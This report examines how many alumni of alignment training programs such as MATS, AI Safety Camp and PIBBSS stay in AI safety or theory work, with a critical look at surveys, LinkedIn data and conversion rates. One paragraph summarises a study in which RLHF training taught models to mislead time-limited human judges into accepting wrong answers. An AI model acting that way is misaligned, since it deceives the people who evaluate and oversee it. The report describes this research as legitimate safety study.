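# Career outcomes of alumni from theoretical alignment training programs

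## Which programs train alignment theorists, and what counts as theory?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their builders and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A smaller group does theoretical alignment research, which mainly produces concepts, definitions or proofs, because they think some of the hardest problems will only appear in systems nobody can test yet. Agent foundations, one branch of this research, is the study of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are in mathematical terms.

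The main programs that train alignment theorists are MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, the online AI Safety Camp, the PIBBSS fellowship and some smaller theory fellowships. They differ a good deal, but in each one newcomers work on a research problem for some weeks or months, usually under someone more experienced. Their later careers are only partly known. The published alumni surveys do not separate theorists from other participants. Theorists are a minority at MATS, so a figure for "MATS alumni" mostly describes people who never did theory.

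### A theory question and an empirical one

Abram Demski supervises an agent-foundations stream at MATS, where a stream is one mentor or mentor team and the fellows they supervise. According to MATS, the stream's guiding question is when one boundedly rational learning process should come to trust another. A boundedly rational process has limited time and computing power, as every real reasoner does.

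Picture two forecasting programs, a small one called A and a much larger one called B. A cannot check B's reasoning, but it has access to B's answers and B's past record. The philosophy of probability supplies a first attempt at a definition. A trusts B about some quantity X if, on learning that B's estimate is p, A adopts p as its own estimate:

E_A[ X | B's estimate of X is p ] = p, for every p.

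One problem is that the equation assumes A can work out everything that follows from what it learns, which a bounded reasoner often can't do. Another is that B's record covers only questions that somebody has already settled, and the questions that matter may be of a different kind. A theorist would look for a definition that a bounded A can meet, then try to prove under which assumptions A does well by relying on it. If A is a human and B is an advanced AI, this is a question about alignment. An experiment on a current model might suggest a better definition, but it would not settle the general case.

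*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which MATS lists among its Summer 2024 cohort's research, is by contrast empirical safety research, work whose main product is experiments on trained models. AI companies often finish training a chatbot by having people rate its answers and rewarding the model for the answers that score well. That could teach the model to give better answers, or merely answers that look better. To test this, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave human judges a limited time, typically three to ten minutes, to decide whether a model's output was correct. The training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and by 18.3% on a programming test. Empirical safety research also includes evaluations and most interpretability, the study of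 what goes on inside a neural network.

Work that starts from a mathematical theory and tests it on neural networks is theory-adjacent. One current MATS stream, for instance, studies "belief-state geometry". A network that learns to predict the next word has to keep track of what might be producing the text, and the mathematics describes the shape that this uncertainty should take. The researchers then look for that shape in the network's internal activity. Theory-adjacent work also includes interpretability based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

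What counts as theory is a matter of judgement. *A Causal Model of Theory-of-Mind in AI Agents*, another Summer 2024 project, is easy to classify as theory because Jack Foxabbott and colleagues extended a formal model of interacting agents to cover reasoning about one another's beliefs, and proved that certain equilibria exist in it. A current stream on how AI systems can prove that their outputs are correct is harder to classify, since its mentors say that their papers often pair a theorem with an experiment. They call their contributions "primarily theoretical", which seems right judging by the main product, but another reader could classify a particular paper differently.

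### How the programs work

Applicants to MATS first choose broad research areas, called tracks, then apply to particular streams, whose mentors rank the candidates. Mentors have long set their own tests. For winter 2023–24, David Dalrymple, who is interested in formal methods, asked applicants to name their favourite formalization of a stochastic hybrid system and explain their choice. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, asked for about ten hours of work on a small open problem. Demski describes an applicant's fit as "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

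The main MATS program is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, who helps them plan and work through obstacles. Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway and present their results at the end. The stipend was $4,800 a month in winter 2023–24. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. MATS expanded to three cohorts a year starting in autumn 2026.

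Many fellows then stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for the extension in recent cohorts, and it says about 75% of all participants continue into it. The extension complicates career counts, because those taken six months after the program include many people who have not really left. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, these people would also have looked like independent researchers on grants, because MATS weighed outside funding when it chose who could extend. Of the 63 fellows in that cohort, 42 applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funded 30.

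AI Safety Camp is a lighter commitment. It runs online and part-time for roughly three months, and participants usually keep a job or continue a degree alongside it. Research leads propose projects, applicants choose among them, and each lead picks a team. The camp has no equivalent of the MATS extension, though teams can continue on their own if they find the time or money. Only some of the projects are theoretical, so the camp's alumni, like those of MATS, are a mix of theorists and others.

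PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) began with a summer research fellowship. The fellowship pairs people who already do research in fields such as biology, philosophy, physics or economics with mentors from alignment. Fellows receive a stipend, and a few have gone on to longer paid affiliate posts. PIBBSS fellows often have an academic career to return to, which many MATS fellows do not, and this matters when counting how many alumni ended up in academia.

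The small theory fellowships vary more in format. Typically, a handful of people work on the agenda of one researcher or small group, as at Dovetail, which does agent foundations research. These programs have so few alumni that two or three careers can change any percentage substantially.

### How much of MATS is theory

In the summer of 2025, MATS still stood for Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS, 2025), although its research had been mostly empirical for years. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

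By MATS's own count, 44% of its winter 2023–24 cohort's research was on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, and 17% on oversight and control, which means supervising models and limiting the harm they could do if misaligned. Agent foundations shared the remaining 21% with several other subjects. If research divides evenly among fellows, that 21% amounts to only about 13 of the 63, and agent foundations accounted for only some of them. For the following summer, MATS planned to cut interpretability to 35% and raise oversight and control to 27%, with evaluations at 17%. This again left 21% for everything else, so the planned changes were almost entirely among the mainly empirical subjects.

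These shares depend on how the work is counted. In that same winter program, interpretability accounted for 44% of the research but featured in 52% of the talks at the end. Some of the interpretability work was also close to theory, since the program's mentors included Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who work on singular learning theory.

Theory fellows are harder to count in later cohorts. Summer 2025 had 98 fellows and 57 mentors across five tracks, but MATS's summary does not break down the fellows by track. MATS's unsigned analysis of Summer 2026 application data, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, reports that 687 of 2,203 applicants ticked the Theory track, as did 36 of the 126 people who received offers. The companion overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026.

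Of the 126 people who received offers, 36 (29%) had ticked Theory, but not all of them necessarily did theory, because applicants could tick several tracks. Since 107 had ticked Empirical, at least 17 of the 36 must have ticked both. That leaves at most 19 people, or 15% of all offers, who had chosen Theory without Empirical. It is unknown how many of those who ticked both joined a theory stream.

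The same data suggest that theory mentors may have liked more applicants than they had places for. Mentors ranked 75 applicants who had ticked Theory, and 36 of them (48%) got an offer, compared with 107 of the 147 ranked applicants (73%) who had ticked Empirical. The tracks overlap, so this is only a plausible reading.

The "Theory" track is also broader than theoretical alignment research. It currently covers agent foundations, formal models of trust and agency, the theory behind mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a network's computations), and AI welfare. Demski's stream is on agent foundations, and another covers a closely related topic, how agents model, merge with and threaten one another. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, seeks a theoretically grounded way to explain what neural networks do. Another stream builds simplified mathematical models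 of how training goes wrong. But the track also has a stream on the moral status of AI systems, which is philosophy but not alignment in the usual sense, and one that aims to make models better at reasoning about questions with no clear right answer. An earlier version of MATS's track page also listed streams on AI security and practical interpretability methods. A fellow from the Theory track may therefore never have been an alignment theorist, so anyone tracing careers has to check which stream each fellow was in.

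Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, explained why the program included so little theory after a reader complained that the Summer 2023 cohort favored work with quick, legible feedback over speculative and neglected ideas. He replied that MATS was then mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning systems built with roughly today's methods, and that most of its research should fit that description. He believed that projects in frequent contact with reality often had the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk. MATS supported speculative agendas mainly as a hedge and for their exploration value, since one of them might help bring about a paradigm change. Kidd also acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors, and said that MATS was looking for other funders so that it could support more speculative research.

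A shortage of theorists offering to mentor probably played a part too. In 2023 MATS turned down only about two of the people who offered, so it can't have rejected many theorists. A shortage explains less now, because 115 people applied to mentor in Summer 2025 and 57 mentored. MATS consults outside experts when choosing mentors. *MATS mentor selection* lists three who worked on cooperative AI, agent foundations or value alignment, six on control or adversarial testing, and six on interpretability. Most of them named more than one field, so these aren't separate groups, but fewer had worked on theory than on control or interpretability.

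### Destinations, and two kinds of staying

An alumnus of any of these programs can turn up in one of nine places:

- Frontier lab: a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including its safety teams.
- Empirical safety team: a group outside those companies whose main product is experiments on trained models. Redwood Research is one. The researchers who test models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are another.
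- Theory organisation: a group that exists mainly to do theoretical work, such as the Alignment Research Center.
- Independent grant: research outside an employer or university, usually on short grants.
- New nonprofit: a safety organisation that the alumnus founded or co-founded.
- Academia: a doctorate, a postdoctoral position or a faculty post.
- Policy: work on AI rules and strategy in government, a think tank or an advocacy group.
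- Outside the field: a job that has nothing to do with AI safety.
- Not traced: public professional sources do not show what the person does now. Plenty of people keep no public profile, so a person who is not traced never counts as having left.

Most of these labels identify a person's employer or funding source, but not the kind of work they do. For example, someone at a frontier lab may be writing proofs, and a doctoral student may be training models.

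Field retention is the share of alumni who work on AI safety of any kind at a stated date. Theory retention is the share of theory-trained alumni who still do theoretical alignment research at that date. Ana, an invented example, is a mathematician who spends the summer of 2023 in an agent-foundations stream and proves a small theorem about when one learner can rely on another. Her grant runs out the next spring, and she takes a job at the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests whether new models can help with cyberattacks. In a survey two years later, she truthfully reports that she works on AI safety, though she has not written a proof since her grant ended. She counts toward field retention but not theory retention, so ten fellows with her career would have a field retention of 100% and a theory retention of zero.

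## How many MATS alumni stay in AI safety, and how reliable are the figures?

Probably between 60% and 80% of MATS alumni still work on AI safety of some kind. The published figures are all near 80%, but they are likely to be somewhat high because people who leave the field are harder to find and have less reason to answer a survey. None of the figures covers theorists separately.

The evidence comes from a survey MATS ran in 2024, a figure MATS has quoted in its announcements since 2025, and a dataset of LinkedIn profiles Christopher Clay compiled in summer 2025.

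### The 2024 survey

MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, the last of which took place in summer 2023. The 72 people who answered made up 46% of those alumni. They described their current work as follows, with the numbers of people worked out from the percentages:

- 49% (35 people) were "working/interning on AI alignment/control".
- 29% (21 people) were "conducting alignment research independently".
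- 1.4% (one person) worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful rather than safer. MATS arrived at this figure after a correction.
- The other 15 people, about 21%, gave some other answer.

The first two groups add up to 56 of the 72, or 78%. This is the survey's closest figure for field retention, and it may be slightly too low for the people who answered. Field retention includes AI safety work of any kind, and some of the other 15 may have been working on AI policy or starting a relevant doctorate. Some may also have gone back to university for a while. About 20% of MATS fellows have no bachelor's degree yet, Ryan Kidd of MATS said in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

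The 21 independent researchers are weaker evidence of lasting careers than the 35 people with jobs or internships, because some people do independent research while they look for something more permanent. MATS also did a smaller follow-up of the 36 fellows who took its four-month extension in 2024, and heard from 18 of them about five months after the extension ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. The retention rate for these 18 is 61% or 83%, depending on whether those four are counted.

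Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were in PhD programs. One had co-founded a new safety organisation, Decode Research. Near the end of the extension, almost all of the 16 fellows who answered a survey about their plans hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab and then did so. One person did join one, but not to work on safety. These numbers are very small and the job market has changed since, but they suggest that many people were still between jobs when a survey would have counted them as having stayed in AI safety.

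The 2024 survey has no breakdown by stream, so it provides almost no information about theorists. To illustrate with an invented number, suppose seven of the 72 respondents had trained in theory streams. The overall field retention of 78% would fit all seven having left the field, if 56 of the other 65 had stayed (86%), or all seven having stayed, if 49 of the other 65 had (75%). Even a breakdown by stream would not show how many stayed in theory, because the category "working on AI alignment/control" covers both theory and experiments.

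### The alumni who did not answer

If 72 people were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total and about 85 did not answer. Let r be the share of those 85 who still worked on AI safety. Then

field retention = (56 + 85r) / 157.

| Share of non-respondents who stayed (r) | Alumni who stayed, out of 157 | Field retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 36% |
| 25% | 77 | 49% |
| 50% | 99 | 63% |
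| 78%, the same as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All | 141 | 90% |

On its own, then, the survey is compatible with any retention rate from about 36% to about 90%.

The bottom of this range is very unlikely, since it requires every non-respondent to have left. A later count also suggests higher retention. In autumn 2025 MATS reported that more than 200 of its pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety or security at organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS had trained about 446 people by the end of that year, including 98 in the summer 2025 cohort, so there can't have been many more than 350 pre-2025 alumni. Two hundred out of 350 is 57%. This is MATS's own count, and it includes people who joined after the survey's four programs, but it would have to be badly wrong for retention to be near 36%.

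The top of the range is also unlikely, because it requires every non-respondent to have stayed when 22% of respondents had not clearly done so. Non-respondents probably stayed at a lower rate than respondents. Many alumni remain in the MATS Slack workspace to hear about jobs and possible collaborators, and someone who has moved to another industry has little use for it. People who tried to stay but couldn't get hired might also ignore a survey about their career success. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd said that many people retrain to a moderate level and then can't get hired. He explained that safety teams have money and want to grow, but they look for people who can soon lead research or manage others, and few applicants meet that standard.

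Some non-respondents were presumably just busy with safety jobs, and being out of work did not stop three of the 18 people in the extension follow-up from answering. If between 45% and 78% of the non-respondents stayed, field retention was between 60% and 78%. The 45% is a guess, but the upper half of the table seems much more plausible than the lower half.

The survey is also getting old. It was meant to cover 157 people, about a third of the 446 MATS had trained by the end of 2025. They entered a much smaller field than later cohorts did, so their retention rate may not apply to those cohorts.

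### The 80% and 10% claims

When MATS invited applications in autumn 2025, it claimed that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded safety or security start-ups that were still active. MATS does not appear to have published how it arrived at either figure.

Without the method, it is hard to know which alumni the 80% covers. MATS may have found out what every pre-2025 alumnus was doing, which would make the figure much better evidence than the survey, or it may have left out the people it could not trace. If MATS traced 80% of its alumni and 80% of those worked on safety, only 64% of all alumni would be known to have stayed. The figure's category, "AI safety/security", is also broader than the survey's "alignment/control". It could include someone who protects a company's models from theft, who might not have described their work as "alignment/control"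 in 2024.

The limit to pre-2025 alumni was sensible because it left out the 75 fellows from summer 2025 who were continuing into a MATS extension. A few months later, in its announcement for summer 2026, MATS dropped the limit and claimed that "about 80% of alumni" worked directly in AI safety or security. The change may just be loose wording. If MATS did include everyone, the 75 extension fellows would be about a sixth of its 446 alumni, and the figure would be less useful than the earlier one.

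The 80% figure doesn't clearly confirm the survey's 78%, because the two describe different groups at different dates and use different definitions. They may be close because non-respondents stayed in the field about as often as respondents, or by chance.

A separate MATS figure suggests that the survey missed people who went into capabilities work. MATS also tracks alumni careers over time, and it reports about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. In the 2024 survey, the ratio was 35 to one. If 80% of alumni work on safety and the eight-to-one ratio applies to all alumni, 10% work on capabilities. That share would be somewhat lower if the ratio leaves out independent researchers, who have no employer. Some of the difference between the two ratios may come from alumni who changed jobs after 2024 or from a stricter definition of safety work. Alumni who went into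 capabilities may also have been reluctant to tell a safety program about it.

The claim about founders has changed too. MATS first described them as co-founding active start-ups, but Kidd's fundraising for the 2026 programs described them as having "founded AI safety orgs or teams". Starting a team inside an existing company is quite different from starting an organisation, and it is unclear whether both descriptions come from the same count. Either way, 10% of at most about 350 pre-2025 alumni is about 35 people or fewer. The number of organisations is probably smaller, because some alumni may have co-founded the same one. MATS's examples include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Timaeus, which does theory-adjacent work based on singular learning theory. Founders who still work on safety presumably count toward the 80% as well, so the two figures shouldn't be added.

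Coefficient Giving, a large funder of MATS, may have better evidence. According to Kidd, it has investigated the program's impact in detail several times, but it has not published the results. AI Safety Camp, by contrast, commissioned an outside study from Arb Research. Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on its own updated impact analysis.

### Clay's dataset of public profiles

Clay searched LinkedIn rather than asking alumni directly. He looked for profiles that listed one of nine fellowships he thought could lead directly to a job in AI safety or AI governance. He found 647 people, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. Many of the others had attended governance programs. His totals for the nine programs add up to 665, perhaps because some people appear under more than one.

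Clay estimated that about 80% of the fellows were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Another 4.5%, or around 30 people, were at frontier labs but not explicitly on a safety team. These figures combine all nine programs, and Clay did not publish a retention rate for MATS or PIBBSS alone.

Clay acknowledged that the 80% is rough. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. When a reader asked for his definition, he said he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He thought the result was about right but advised people to treat it as an indication rather than a conclusion. The dataset also includes people who were still in a fellowship. If Clay counted them as working in AI safety, they raised the percentage even though they had not yet decided whether to stay in the field.

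The larger problem is that the dataset includes only people who list a fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimated that it covers between a third and a half of all alumni. If it covers half, and 80% of the people in it work in AI safety, the rate for all alumni could be between 40% and 90%. If it covers a third, the range is 27% to 93%. The range for the MATS survey is similarly wide, from 36% to 90%.

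One commenter noted that 218 MATS profiles is less than half of the 446 alumni MATS claims, and suggested two reasons the rest might be missing. People who have left AI safety may drop MATS from their profiles because their new employers have never heard of it. Senior people in the field may remove it to avoid requests for advice from strangers. The commenter thought the first was more common, which seems right, since far more people change industry than become well known enough to get many such requests. If so, the true retention rate is below 80%.

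This is also why Clay's figure adds little support to MATS's figures. All of them are near 80%, but a LinkedIn search and an alumni survey are both likely to miss people who left AI safety, so the figures could agree closely and all be too high.

The dataset is more useful for measuring how often people do more than one fellowship, because that does not depend on Clay's judgement of what counts as safety work.

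| | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 45 (20.6%) | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 8 (25.8%) | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| All nine programs | 647 | 139 (21.5%) | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Most of these repeat fellows at MATS had done the other program first. The true number of repeat fellows is probably higher, because people are less likely to list less competitive programs on LinkedIn. Clay was surprised that more than 10% of all fellows did another fellowship afterwards, and thought this was inefficient. Others disagreed because a fellowship provides a few months of money and mentorship, and some people need six months rather than three to change careers.

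In retention figures, someone who moves from one fellowship to another appears to have stayed in the field, even though nobody has yet offered them a permanent job. Repeat fellowships can also lead to double counting. Clay found nine people who had gone directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp. Both programs could count each of them as a success, so adding the two programs' alumni totals together would overstate the number of people.

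### How much is due to MATS?

A high retention rate does not show that MATS caused people to stay. They might have worked on AI safety anyway.

The 2024 survey asked alumni what they thought MATS had done for them. According to MATS, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. (The retention figure is also 78%, by coincidence.) Only people with a publication could answer, so the percentage is probably based on fewer than 72 people. "Possibly" is also a weak word, since someone who saw a one-in-five chance that they would not have written their paper without MATS could honestly have chosen it. 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

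Founders gave more specific answers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland's organization, Timaeus, works on developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's structure forms during training. He thought that something like this agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably sped it up by more than a year. Both men know their own histories better than an outsider could, but they had to guess what would have happened without MATS, and people who have benefited from a program may overstate its influence.

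Before the survey came out, Kidd wrote that MATS emphasises "acceleration over conversion", meaning that it focuses more on speeding up people already heading into AI safety than on recruiting people who would otherwise have done something else. His reason was that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants at the time, and many of those it rejected were already capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. He thought that without MATS, junior researchers would realistically get some funding, move to a city with other researchers and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

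If he is right, many fellows already intended to work in AI safety before they arrived. A program that chose such people but taught them nothing might also have a high retention rate. MATS has become more selective since then. It made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants (6%) for summer 2026, so selection could have a larger effect now.

The obvious way to separate the effects of selection from those of training is to compare fellows with similar people who didn't get in. When Kidd discussed this with critics in 2026, some suggested following up applicants who narrowly missed a place. Another suggestion was to choose at random among the best applicants for one cohort. Kidd was sceptical of a lottery because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and he worried that they would not accept it. He also thought that advanced AI might be only a few years away, which would make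 weakening even one cohort a serious loss. The most important results can also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to contacting people MATS has already rejected. A member of another training program raised a different problem, which is that most of a program's impact may come from its few best participants, and nobody just below the cut-off is comparable to them. That would be a serious problem for a study of impact, but it matters less for a study of retention, which counts every fellow equally.

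A comparison of this kind could focus on theory. Of the Theory-track applicants whom mentors ranked for summer 2026, 36 got an offer and 39 did not. If MATS asked both groups in 2029 whether they were doing theoretical alignment research, it would have the first direct evidence of whether the program keeps people in theory. The comparison would be imperfect, because mentors presumably ranked the stronger applicants higher and some of the 39 will find another way in. MATS would also have to check who actually joined a theory stream and get more than 46% of both groups to reply.

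## What became of AI Safety Camp participants?

An outside firm traced 101 people who attended AI Safety Camp between 2020 and 2022 and concluded that about 8% of them had plausibly become safety researchers because of the camp. This conversion rate leaves out people who were probably heading into AI safety anyway. The MATS figures of about 80% include such people, so a program could easily have both a conversion rate of 8% and a field retention of 80%.

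Nobody seems to have published a separate count for the camp's theorists. Readers can follow a few of them through project lists and write-ups, and at least one of the best known moved from theory into interpretability.

### How Arb Research traced the participants

The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, a small consultancy, which published it in early 2024. Arb discloses the commission at the top of the assessment, but the two organisations have other ties. The organisers say that Arb grew out of conversations at the camp, and they count two of its founders as alumni. One founder, Gavin Leech, answered Arb's survey and was among the respondents who called the camp pivotal to their move into AI safety. By the organisers' account, Leech stepped aside and gave the work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Holton's co-author, Misha Yagudin, had taken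 part in early editions.

Arb surveyed people from every camp, and 24 of the 249 participants (about 10%) replied. Four of them (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, although Arb gives the number as five elsewhere. Another eight said the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already going. With so few replies, Leech's own answer noticeably affects the results.

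Seventeen of the 24 (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. This is the closest thing to a field retention figure for the camp, but it's much weaker evidence than the MATS survey, which 46% of alumni answered. Arb also calculated a minimum conversion rate of 4 in 249 (1.6%), which assumes the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply.

To get around the missing replies, Arb looked people up. It chose camps 4, 5 and 6 because they were old enough for later careers to be visible and all ran online. It then narrowed the group down:

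| Participants of camps 4 to 6 | People | Share of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Traced by Arb | 101 | 100% |
| Had written something on AI or AI safety, including blog posts | 67 | 66% |
| Had a publication on AI or AI safety | 48 | 48% |
| Had none before camp and at least one after it | 21 | 21% |
| Also had no earlier research background, and plausibly changed career because of camp | 8 | 8% |

For the group of 21, Arb did not count the camp project or any follow-up to it, so people who only wrote up their team's results did not qualify. Eight remained after Arb removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have published without the camp.

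Holton thought this was the most reasonable of the estimates and predicted, with 70% confidence, that future camps run the same way would convert 5–10% of participants. He had expected nearly everyone to be on a path into AI safety already, and was surprised to find clear cases of people who changed direction.

The rate is based on only eight people. If we treat the 101 as a random sample of similar participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 15%. A 70% interval would be about 6% to 11%, almost as wide as Holton's range. His range therefore leaves little room for mistakes about who belonged among the eight, which are probably a bigger problem than sampling error.

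### Is a first publication a good test?

Many people work on AI safety without publishing research. Marcel Mir joined the 2024 camp after a law degree, and his team worked out how AI companies could document their training data under the EU's AI Act. He later wrote that the camp had been his way into AI governance, and that he was about to start at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. Someone with that career could fail Arb's test, as could an engineer on a company's safety team, or a machine learning researcher who switched to safety after camp but had already published on something else.

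The test also counts people it shouldn't. Any paper about AI was enough to put someone among the 21, even if it had nothing to do with safety. Someone who published once and then left the field would also count.

The harder problem is that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, as Arb acknowledges. A second-year doctoral student who attended in 2021 would quite likely have published a first paper by 2024 with or without the camp. Excluding people with research experience removes some of these cases, but not determined beginners who would have entered the field another way. Adam Shimi's case shows how hard this is to judge from a publication record. His team at camp 4 studied what it means for a system to pursue a goal and wrote a long series of posts. But he was working on the question before he applied, and the organisers think he would probably have written about as much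 without the camp.

Lucius Bushnaq, who attended camp 6, is a much better case for the camp. He says it got him into the field, and that he knows of no other formal program, then or now, that could have done the same for him. But organisers are most likely to hear from people like him, because people whose lives the camp didn't change have little reason to write in.

A comparison with rejected applicants would help here, as it would for MATS. In 2022 the camp received 229 applications to join teams. Arb found participants through public sources and could have looked up rejected applicants the same way. If 5% of them had also published for the first time and seemed to have changed career, most of the camp's 8% could not be attributed to the camp. The case for the camp would be much stronger if almost none had, though selection could explain some of the difference, since the organisers presumably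 tried to pick the better applicants.

### What a new researcher costs

Arb used its conversion rate to estimate what the camp spends to produce one new researcher:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget / (participants × conversion rate)

It assumed 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000, the range the organisers had proposed. Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the camp, has since reported that the 2025 edition cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends.

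| Yearly budget | Cost if 10% convert | Cost if 5% convert |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (low proposal) | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $189,000 (actual, 2025) | $18,900 | $37,800 |
| $300,000 (high proposal) | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb's headline figure of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the middle two of its four results. Using the actual 2025 budget, and still assuming 100 participants, raises the range to about $19,000 to $38,000. Using the 95% interval for the conversion rate instead of 5–10% widens it to $13,000 to $47,000.

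By comparison, Arb found that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people learning to do AI safety research came to about $53,000 a year per person. A working researcher cost the fund about $80,000 a year. The camp looks cheap next to either, but it usually pays for only the first step. Bushnaq's team, for example, received $125,000 from the same fund after the camp ended. Many participants also contribute around a hundred hours of their own time, most of it unpaid or nearly so. For 100 participants, that would be about five years of full-time work.

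The conversion rate may also have changed since 2022. Some projects at camp 6 had established researchers as mentors. Now anyone can apply to lead a project, and the organisers accepted most proposals for the 2024 camp. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for two funders, thought the project leaders had become markedly weaker. Bushnaq looked briefly at the 2024 projects and thought they seemed no worse than those at his own camp. Both judged the projects rather than what happened to the participants, so it is still unclear whether the conversion rate has changed.

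### Jobs, founders and grants

AI Safety Camp's organisers keep a record of where alumni went. They published it while raising money for the tenth edition, after running eight editions with 74 teams and 251 participants, and included an updated version in their next funding appeal in December 2024. Ellen put the total at 43 jobs and 10 new organisations in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*.

The updated list does contain 10 organisations with alumni among their founders. The figure of 43 is harder to reproduce, because the list has 29 jobs, one contract, 11 internships or research scholarships, and at least 16 founders. Apollo Research is the largest employer, with four jobs, followed by Conjecture, an AI safety company, with three.

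Only two of the 29 jobs were at frontier labs, one at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The contract was at a third, Anthropic. The organisers consider positions at OpenAI harmful on balance and have serious concerns about the other labs, so their count includes some jobs they wish alumni hadn't taken.

The list includes very little theoretical work. One alumnus interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on agent foundations, and two took jobs at Timaeus, whose work is close to theory. Some alumni at the other organisations may be doing theory, and the list leaves out most doctoral students and independent researchers, who are among the most likely to do it.

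The ninth camp added about 150 people, so roughly 400 had taken part by the time of the update. The 29 jobs and 16 founders would account for about 11% of them if nobody is counted twice. That figure covers only positions the organisers know about and includes jobs that have ended, such as one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, so it isn't a retention rate.

Comments under the earlier appeal show that the organisers' record of alumni was incomplete. Bushnaq, who worked at Apollo Research, wrote that three other people there were also camp alumni, then corrected this to five. The organisers realised they had missed some of them and, after checking, counted six alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders. Bushnaq also pointed out that a grant to his own team was missing. The organisers had not yet gone through their alumni's LinkedIn profiles, so other people may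 well be missing too. MATS also counts Apollo among its alumni's start-ups, so the two programs' records overlap.

Grants to projects that began at the camp grew from $613,000 in the first record to about $1.4 million in the second. A team that drafted policy proposals for high-risk AI received $594,000 of the second total, or 43%. Two theoretical projects, Bushnaq's ($125,000) and one on bounded rationality ($30,000), received about 11%. A project led by Ellen, which tries to show that advanced AI can't be controlled, received $305,000. Many alignment researchers doubt its argument, but its main product is theoretical, and including it raises the theoretical share to a third.

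There is little newer information. In its latest fundraiser, which ran until March 2026, AI Safety Camp said it was still helping participants find jobs and start organisations after 11 editions, but gave no new alumni count. Arb's tracing is still the best evidence, but it covers nobody who attended after 2022.

### Where the theorists went

The successful alumni Arb named mostly do empirical work. Arb described Leech, who was doing a doctorate in AI at Bristol, as typical of the survey respondents who credited the camp. His camp project was software for testing whether AI agents cause unwanted side effects. Among the eight people from the tracing, Arb singled out Fabien Roger as representative and Alex Mallen as apparently the most impactful. Roger was then at Redwood Research and Mallen at EleutherAI, and both groups mainly run experiments on models. Neither man is credited on the papers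 and posts that came out of camps 4 to 6, so it isn't clear whether either did theory at camp. This job information is from early 2024 and may have changed since.

Bushnaq did theoretical work at camp with Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin, mentored by the independent researcher John Wentworth. They studied why some systems are modular, meaning made of parts that depend little on one another. McDougall (2022) writes in *Selection Theorems* that the team wanted to know how to measure modularity and what causes it in systems that learn or evolve. One idea from biology is that modular systems have an advantage when the demands on them change one at a time. For example, an animal whose food changes while its predators stay the same does better if it can adapt its feeding without impairing its ability to escape.

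The work is relevant to alignment because an AI's goals might sit in a part separate from its knowledge of the world. Researchers could then look for that part and perhaps change it. The team's main output was theoretical. It produced a review of the biological literature, an attempt at a definition and a list of experiments for others to run. Only one person wrote code, and the team's ideas were much more developed than its results.

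Bushnaq then joined Apollo, where he worked on interpretability. He has said that the camp research still influenced his work there, and that some of Apollo's interpretability agenda was related to ideas he developed at the camp. He counts as retained in the field, but whether he counts as retained in theory depends on how one classifies his later work, which is probably best described as "theory-adjacent". Arb's assessment listed him as a research scientist at Apollo in early 2024, but like the others he may have moved since.

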